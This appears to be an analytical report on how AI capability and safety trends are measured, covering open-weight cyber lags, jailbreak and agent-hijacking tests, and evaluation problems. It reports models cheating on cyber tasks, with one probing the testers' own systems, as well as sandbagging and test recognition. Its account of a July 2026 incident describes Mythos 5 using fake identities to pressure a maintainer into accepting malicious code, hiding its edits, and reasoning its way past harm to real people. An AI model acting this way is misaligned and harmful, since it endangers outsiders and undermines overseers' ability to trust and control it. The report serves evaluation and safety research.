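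Between May and July, the overall lag appeared to fall from eight months to six. This is weak evidence that China was catching up, because CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek trailed furthest. On PortBench, which stayed in the suite, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro's earlier 44%, a difference well within the margin of error.

GLM-5.2 also had a better reputation than its scores supported. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described online excitement that it could match models like Opus 4.8 at agent work, and Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. But CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

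*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was far behind leading American models at attacking software. It did not gain the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while leading American models did so in 20 on average. All 41 tasks concern one component of the Chrome browser, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score was based only on these tasks, so it had a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

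The institutes gave no lag in months for Kimi K3. Its results on The Last Ones allow a rough estimate, which depends on what counts as matching an earlier model. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while Opus 4.6, which was five months older, had averaged 16 in AISI's April tests. Kimi K3 also completed the whole range once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The most capable American models completed it six or seven times in ten, and no open-weight model had yet matched that reliability.

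### Results since August 2026

Estimates of the lag also varied widely for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, which was then two months old. GLM-5.3 also scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's result. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview in July, so if the two setups were similar, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with a model four months older.

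Government testers confirmed that the improvement was large. In a September assessment quoted by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI safety institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Epoch AI, which combines several cyber benchmarks into one index, found a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at the level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The length of the lag depends on the date it is measured from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's" best open-weight model with closed models from 6 to 7 months ago. If those months are counted back from the newsletter, the matching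 closed models date from March or April, and the lag measured from GLM-5.3's release in August is only four to five months.

The newest government result is from 8 December, when UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new ranges. Mythos 5 came out about four and a half months before Kimi's launch in October, and about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November and lost control over how people used the model.

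*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results. On Doing Life, a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. In a harder version that starts outside the network, Kimi succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in none. Both failed all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, which shows that both fell short of GPT-6 Astra but not which of the two was better. With so few attempts, the tests could miss a moderate lead by either model.

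This test did not cover exploit development, a skill Moonshot deliberately weakened before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag could therefore be longer for writing exploits than for moving through a network, at least until someone retrains the model to restore the skill.

### Closing, steady or widening?

The main evidence that open-weight models are closing the gap with the frontier is that AISI's estimate of the gap fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) interpreted the drop this way. But the two ranges overlap, and AISI has not published the 2025 results behind the 6–10 month estimate. AISI's Trends Report of December 2025 gave a range of 4–8 months, which overlaps with both.

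Some claims of a closing gap compare scores rather than time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low gap of around 3 percent. Such a gap shrinks as tests become saturated, even if Chinese models still reach each score just as many months later.

By contrast, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's general index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. One month is too small a change to show that the gap is widening, since a single release a few weeks earlier or later could account for it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* repeats the same figure from a Mozilla report.

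For computer security, the evidence best supports a lag that shortened somewhat between 2025 and mid-2026 and has been roughly steady since. UK AISI says the gap has "broadly held", and other work fits this. A newsletter copied on 4o4-ai reports that Lyptus's time-horizon study put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind.

If the leaders are speeding up, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in months holds steady or shrinks. When the leaders' time horizon doubles every D months, a group that trails by L months can handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L ÷ D). With a lag of 8 months and a doubling time of 8 months, the leaders' tasks are twice as long. With a lag of 5.5 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, they are 2.25 times as long, even though the lag is shorter. This is why AISI could report a shorter lag in July 2026 and, in the same month, join CAISI in finding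 Kimi K3 significantly below the leaders.

### How one release can change the figure

A single exceptional model can make the lag look much longer on one measure and leave it unchanged on another. Suppose the leaders gain 50 points a month and the best open-weight model is 250 points below their trend, or five months behind. Then a new leader scores 350 points above the trend. The open-weight model is now 600 points behind the best model, or 12 months at the old pace. But it still matches the same five-month-old model, so a tester who measures the lag by matching will report no change.

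A jump like this happened in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, whose ability to exploit software flaws Epoch AI later judged to be about seven months ahead of trend. The open-weight models AISI had tested for its July estimate only matched closed models from before April, so the estimate couldn't show how long open-weight models would take to make the same jump, and AISI warned that it did not predict this. The results for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro now suggest that open-weight models took roughly the usual four to five months, so the jump didn't give defenders the extra time that the old trend would have implied.

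When a developer keeps a strong model private, the measured lag depends on whether the count starts when the model is finished or when it is released. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in July, the lag is two months from release but six from completion. Defenders with access in January would have all six months to prepare, while everyone else would have two. CAISI's May chart covered only publicly released models, but its July results included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted. Including it probably made little difference, since Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported within a month that the public GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. The choice would matter much more if a company kept a clearly better model private for half a year.

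Keeping a model private might also slow the followers. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits, because Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so the answers wouldn't be in the training data. If so, followers would learn blocked skills late and couldn't learn from an unreleased model.

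Filtered distillation is a plausible explanation for Kimi K3 but doesn't fit every Chinese model. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber, where filtered distillation should have made the lag longer. Officials therefore shouldn't count on blocked requests or delayed releases to give them more warning time.

According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027.

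## Tracking whether safeguards keep up

Open-weight models take months to match closed ones, but this delay gives defenders time only if the closed models' safeguards hold. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, use separate models to monitor conversations, and ban users who misuse the service. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these measures.

Safeguards are harder to track than capabilities. A cyber task stays the same from year to year, but safeguards are tested by human attackers, who get better with practice. Developers also change their defences after release, often because testers have reported a weakness, so a result may not apply to the current system. A failed attack is weak evidence that a safeguard is secure, because testers who gave up after ten hours might have succeeded with more time or a better idea.

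### Expert hours as a measure

AISI measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a class of harmful requests, such as those about biological weapons. The jailbreak must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI looks for universal attacks because a single answer is of little use to an attacker. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.6 system card that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would need far more effort and the model's work would get worse.

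By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A pass-or-fail record would therefore have shown no progress, but the time needed to break the systems did. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new attack.

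The seven-hour figure applies only to the first attacker. If that person publishes the attack, the next one may need ten minutes, as with the earlier system. How quickly the developer finds and fixes a published attack, which expert hours don't measure, therefore matters as much as how long the attack took to discover.

A single attack time also depends on luck. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work. If two equally well-defended systems are each attacked once, the chance that one takes at least r times as long as the other is:

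2 ÷ (1 + r)

A tenfold difference would then arise by luck 18% of the time, and a fortyfold difference 5% of the time. This probably overstates the role of luck, because experts work methodically and try known attacks first. Public attacks also failed on the later system, which is separate evidence that it was better defended. But a twofold or threefold difference between single attempts would mean very little.

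### Why two systems are not a trend

AISI had compared two unnamed systems on one class of request, choosing one of the most heavily defended. Public accounts soon treated the result as a finding about AI in general. The UK government's press release described "huge strides", though it added that every system was still vulnerable and that protection varied between companies. Computer Weekly reported that attack times had risen "across multiple model generations".

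The biology result doesn't necessarily apply to safeguards as a whole. Another fortyfold rise would have brought the time needed to find a universal jailbreak to about 290 hours within six months, or by April 2026 at the latest, since AISI's report covered models released up to October 2025. That April, OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-5.5 that AISI had needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests. Cyber and biology are different classes, so this doesn't show that biological safeguards had stopped improving.

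Results vary with the type of request, the developer and access to the weights. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies gave rough figures for request type and developer. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. He called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

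Open-weight models are the hardest to protect, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. According to a summary published with Davies' talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. One possible defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that this worked well on open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

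A tester could therefore show rapid progress or almost none, depending on which two systems and which requests went into the comparison.

### Capable models are not necessarily safer

The AI Security Institute found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its robustness, or resistance to attack. It took attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a security company, and compared how often they succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness. Some researchers had expected safeguards to improve automatically as models became more capable, because a smarter model might recognise that someone was trying to trick it.

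The correlation is the square root of that figure, about 0.31. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, as Davies also noted, but the effect was tiny compared with the fortyfold difference between AISI's two systems. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defences. A more capable model can be easier to attack if its monitor is too weak to interpret everything the model can.

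The finding is better evidence against a strong link than against a moderate one. With 20 models, for example, a measured correlation of 0.31 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.66. GPQA also separates the best models poorly, which could hide part of a real relationship.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another Gray Swan contest, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates varied widely between models, and the differences didn't consistently follow capability. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but the reverse was not true, so old attacks collected from less robust models are a poor test of a more robust one.

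### Instructions planted in an agent's input

In agent hijacking, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in an email, document or web page. An agent that reads it while working for a user may follow those instructions. CAISI has tested this more than once, mostly to compare Chinese and American models.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio puts only an upper limit on how often the American models followed such instructions. DeepSeek's rate can't have been above 100%, so if 12 is the ratio of the two averages, the American rate was at most about 8%.

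The next detailed results came in July 2026, when CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks. CAISI planted instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Taken alone, this looks like a large improvement on DeepSeek's result ten months earlier.

An older experiment shows why public attacks can't establish whether safeguards are keeping up. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. American and British testers then developed new attacks specifically for this model and tried them on tasks they hadn't used during development. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. Tracking only the old attacks would have shown a large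 gain in security, even though an attacker who developed new ones could still succeed most of the time.

In the same experiment, the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so the model must have resisted some of the tasks nearly every time. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, since the tasks range in harm from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom.

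In July 2026, CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model and records the success rate after each new candidate attack. Like expert hours, this measures how much effort an attack takes. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. The test covered only one malicious task and one way of planting the instructions for it.

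GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than earlier Chinese models, but American models still had a lead. Nobody can say how much that lead shrank, because the September 2025 figure is a ratio of averages, while the July 2026 results are a zero on known attacks and a curve for new ones. CAISI's published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came between the two, and Kimi K3, which came soon after, don't cover hijacking.

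### Where safeguards stood in 2026

| Model | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | AISI | Universal cyber jailbreak after six expert hours |
| GPT-5.6, before its July release | AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours |
| GLM-5.2, July | CAISI | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests but no exploit-writing tasks |
| Kimi K3, July | AISI and CAISI | Safeguards didn't prevent exploit writing or simulated attacks |
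| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | Refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks |

The GPT-5.6 result comes from OpenAI's system card, as reported by Penligent, a security company. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks and didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar attacks.

FAR.AI, a safety research group, reached a very different result for the same model family later that month. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The group found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000. It did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI may have failed where AISI had succeeded because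 of the fixes OpenAI made before release, or because AISI's experts were better at this kind of attack.

GLM-5.2's results depended on how CAISI framed the request. The model refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI tested the American models with the protections that ordinary users face and the open-weight models as downloaded. This fairly compares what people can do with each model, but not how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

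OpenAI runs the same refusal tests on successive models, so its published results come close to a proper time series. The figures below cover the models' own refusals, without the separate monitors.

| Share of responses | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, on the most dangerous biology requests | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Helpful, on harmless biology requests | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |
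| Safe, on cyber requests drawn from real use | 96.4% | 92.8% | 98.1% |

Biology safeguards weakened slightly while cyber safeguards improved, so safeguards don't all move in the same direction, even across one developer's models. GPT-5.4 was the safest of the three on dangerous biology requests, but it refused almost a third of the harmless ones. If a safeguard series leaves out harmless requests, a model could score well by refusing everything.

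These tests mostly show how a model handles requests, not how well it withstands a determined attacker. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 98% of the cyber requests above but refused only 59% of those in the jailbreak set. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of that set, so the share getting through fell from 41% to 8.5%. The gain is substantial, but an attacker can keep whichever attack works and ignore the rest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also retested earlier jailbreaks on Astra and used automated attackers to search for new ones.

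On this evidence, the best-defended closed models had become harder to misuse by late 2026, but shortly before release, AISI's experts could still break the safeguards on some of them in less than a working day. For open-weight models, prompt-based tests give only a lower bound on the risk.

### What a usable series would need

To show a trend, testers would have to repeat the same attack exercise on each new system. Each exercise would need the same number of experts with similar experience, each working alone under the same time limit. Under the earlier assumption about luck, ten successful experts per system would be enough to detect a difference of about 2.5 times. If they averaged seven hours each, the work would take 70 hours for one system and one class of request.

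Failed attempts must count as well. Suppose five experts have up to ten hours each. Three succeed after 4, 6 and 9 hours, and two run out of time. The average for those who succeeded is 6.3 hours, which makes the system look weaker than it is. With a constant chance of success, the better estimate is the total time worked divided by the number of successes:

(4 + 6 + 9 + 10 + 10) ÷ 3 = 13 hours

Even experts with the same qualifications will have better tools next year. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated way of finding universal jailbreaks. Testers can correct for this by running their own reference system that never changes, such as an open-weight model with a fixed monitor. If new experts need eight hours to break it one year and four the next, attackers have become twice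 as fast. A new system that takes eight hours to break in the second year is then about as well defended as one that took 16 in the first. Testers should also record the cost of computing, or automation will make safeguards look weaker when attackers have only replaced their own time with machine time.

The classes of request need to stay fixed too, with separate results for biology, cyber and any others. Each class should include both openly malicious requests and ordinary-looking technical tasks, since GLM-5.2 responded so differently to the two. The standard for success should cover both whether the model answered and how good the answer was.

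Finally, the series needs a rule for patched systems. The simplest is to treat every change to the safeguards as a new version with its own date and keep the old result. Testers would then rerun the old attacks to check the repair and give experts the usual number of hours to look for new ones. Only the result of the new search belongs on the trend line, because a developer can block a known attack without making the next one harder to find. AISI has no such result for the released version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI's six-hour attack, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented AISI from checking the final setup. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards.

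## Checking that a score reflects real ability

Testers can keep every setting the same, record every result correctly and still report a false trend. The answers may have been in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may cheat by reaching the answer in a way the testers ruled out. It may sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. It may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in real use.

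| Problem | Effect on a score | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high | Too steep if newer models have seen more of the test |
| Cheating | Too high when it works, too low when it wastes the token budget | Too steep if successful cheating becomes more common |
| Sandbagging | Too low | Too flat if newer models do it more |
| Test recognition | Too high or too low | Can make newer models look safer, or more dangerous, than they are |

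As with lenient grading, the error distorts the trend most when it changes from one model to the next. Suppose four successive models could score 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, but the last two deliberately fail a fifth of the tasks they could solve. Those two would score 40% and 48%, so progress would seem to stop for one generation and then resume more slowly.

### Answers seen in training

Contamination tends to get worse with time. Once a benchmark is public, people discuss it and post solutions, and the training data of later models is more likely to include this material. Testers can estimate the effect by running an old and a new model on both public and private tasks. Suppose the old model scores 40% on the public set and 35% on the private set, while the new model scores 70% and 50%. The public score rose by 30 points and the private score by 15. Contamination could explain up to 15 points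 of the public rise, but so could training aimed at the skills in the public test, which would be a real but narrow gain.

The AI Security Institute doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, to prevent misuse, and this should also limit contamination. The protection is incomplete for closed models, because testers usually have to send the tasks to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them. CAISI also uses held-out benchmarks to limit contamination.

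### Cheating on cyber tasks

In UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, a model has to hack a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, while staying within a stated scope. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (UK AISI, July 2026) measured how often models went outside that scope or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal. Nobody had prompted them to cheat. A language model acting as a monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run and marked any cheating it found. AISI refined the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. The monitor may still miss cases, so the rates are lower limits.

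*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports how often each of five models cheated over 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, chance could not plausibly explain the difference between the highest and lowest rates, but it could explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

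These are rates of attempted cheating, and many attempts fail. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, where a setup error had made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

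UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods matter more. If that holds over a longer period, cheating would raise AISI's curves without steepening them much. But the study covers only recent models, so it can't show whether the 2023 models at the start of those curves cheated as often or as successfully.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was a poor way to detect it. They didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, since it often didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

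AISI's staff therefore read transcripts, the full records of what a model did, for every capability evaluation it publishes. To the best of AISI's knowledge, none of its published results include successful cheating. AISI doesn't say how it rescored runs in which staff found cheating, and the choice of rule affects the score. If a model succeeds honestly in 50 of 100 runs, succeeds by cheating in 10 and fails in 40, counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 50%, while excluding them gives about 56%.

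| Treatment of the 10 cheated runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% |
| Leave them out | 56% |
| Count them as failures | 50% |
| Rerun them with the shortcut closed | Between 50% and 60% |

Leaving out the runs where the model used a shortcut assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the others. That is probably too generous, since models have more reason to look for shortcuts on tasks they can't otherwise solve. Counting the runs as failures is too harsh, because the model might have found an honest solution if the shortcut had been closed. Closing the shortcut and rerunning the task is the best of these options, but it takes time and money.

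A few cheated runs can greatly distort scores on the hardest tasks because there are so few of these tasks. AISI's historical comparisons use only eight expert-level tasks, so a shortcut that always works on one of them would add 12.5 percentage points to a score. METR's time horizons also depend on a small number of long tasks, and UK AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

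### What a search for sandbagging can rule out

By late 2025, the AI Security Institute had found that models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when testers told them to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Its staff found no such case in more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests, though in a few of them, a model identified the situation as a test.

A clean result from 2,700 transcripts puts a low limit on how common visible sandbagging was. If it had occurred in 0.11% of runs, or about one in 900, the chance of finding none would have been 5%:

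(1 − 0.0011)^2700 ≈ 0.05

The limit is weaker if reviewers miss cases. If they recognise only one in ten, the true rate could be as high as 1.1%. The limit is also weaker for any single model. If the transcripts came equally from 30 models, each would have 90, and a model that sandbagged in 3% of its runs could still show no sign of it. A low average rate also doesn't rule out sandbagging on a few of the most dangerous tasks, where it would matter most.

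The larger difficulty is that a deliberate failure can look the same as an honest one. Reviewers can tell them apart only if something in the record, usually the model's reasoning, shows why the model failed, and AISI's cheating study showed how much that reasoning can leave out. The review is good evidence that models up to 2025 didn't openly plan to underperform. It is much weaker evidence about sandbagging that leaves no trace, and it doesn't cover models released since.

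A search can also miss a whole batch of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests that a setup error had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of runs with internet access that included the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

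Reading alone can't settle the question, so AISI has also compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, where one team creates models that deliberately underperform and another tries to identify them. Weak elicitation flattens a curve just as sandbagging does, so a low score needs investigation before anyone concludes that the model underperformed on purpose.

### The July 2026 incident

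In late July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Both choices were standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time, according to its *Incident Report*.

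In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files intended to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

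AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

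UK AISI accepted part of the responsibility. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. These mistakes don't explain every case, because some agents went beyond the task's scope even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

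The incident also makes the scores from those runs harder to interpret. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. The runs were therefore not independent, although the usual formulas for error assume independence. A failure under the faulty prompt was also poor evidence that the agent couldn't solve the challenge, since it had been looking for a solution outside the range.

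### Did the model think the targets were real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as characters in the test. UK AISI examined this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and an accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers restarted the run just before the model submitted the malicious code, using a summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. From then on, a simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

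With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25, which is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 30%. Yet when they asked the model directly, it usually needed only about four additions to answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Asking a model what is acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does during a long task.

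Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the year, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The clearly invalid reasons that the researchers identified all favoured continuing with the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they couldn't test this without access to the training data.

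This matters to anyone who uses a model's reasoning to check its behavior. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's explanation made its actions sound legitimate.

### When models recognise a test

To see whether the behaviour was more general, the same researchers wrote 100 simulated cyber challenges and gave them to eight models. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main stated reason for not going through with an attack.

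| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
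| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is not yet a reliable safety trend. The newer Anthropic models may have behaved better because of improved training, or because they recognised what the test was for. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended and respects its limits. The newer models raised this possibility much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, and the published results can't settle it.

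Two of the other low rates also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mostly because it ran into practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process, and its rate might have been higher with a larger limit.

Recognition can also inflate results. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may attack more freely than it would in real use, so 32% could be too high. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements in 24% of runs, and the other models did so in fewer than 10%.

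Testers can't just discard those runs, because models also make this claim when it is false. Mythos 5 did so in July, and OpenAI found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic from real work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says nothing is real. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether a model is safe to use, but the measured rate is still a poor estimate of how often the behaviour would occur outside a test.

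There is much less evidence on how recognition affects capability scores. But models can find clues about who is testing them. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an agent exploring one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, along with the person running the test. The few cases noted in the 2025 review therefore don't show how often newer models recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

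### Safer tests and the cost to comparability

AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in cyber tests. It is building controls that allow only the connections a task needs, and monitoring that can block actions during a run. Before July, it relied on general security monitoring, which caught the problem only afterwards. AISI also now checks more carefully that each task can be solved in the intended way. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

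The main change is that testers no longer rely on a model to behave well. Before the incident, AISI thought that models with alignment training might not need explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone. It now limits in advance what a model could do if it ignored its instructions, because a test of whether a model is trustworthy can't assume that it is.

These protections make measurement harder. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI simulated the whole environment when it tested the model before release. Nothing the model did could reach a real person, but it usually recognised the simulation. Restricting internet access can also lower a model's score without the model being less able. A model that could download any tool in June may do worse in October if it no longer can, so testers need to link the old and new results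 through models tested under both sets of rules.

### A working checklist

Before adding a new point to a trend line, testers can take these steps:

- Read the transcripts of all surprising successes, plus a random sample of the other runs. Include failures, since sandbagging appears only there. If a problem occurs in 1% of runs, reading about 300 gives a 95% chance of including at least one case. Judge what the model did before reading its explanation. AISI has released two free tools that help with this work, Inspect Scout and Transect.
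- Rerun suspicious successes with the shortcut closed and a clean environment, so that nothing left over from an earlier run can help. Decide how to score the reruns before seeing the results.
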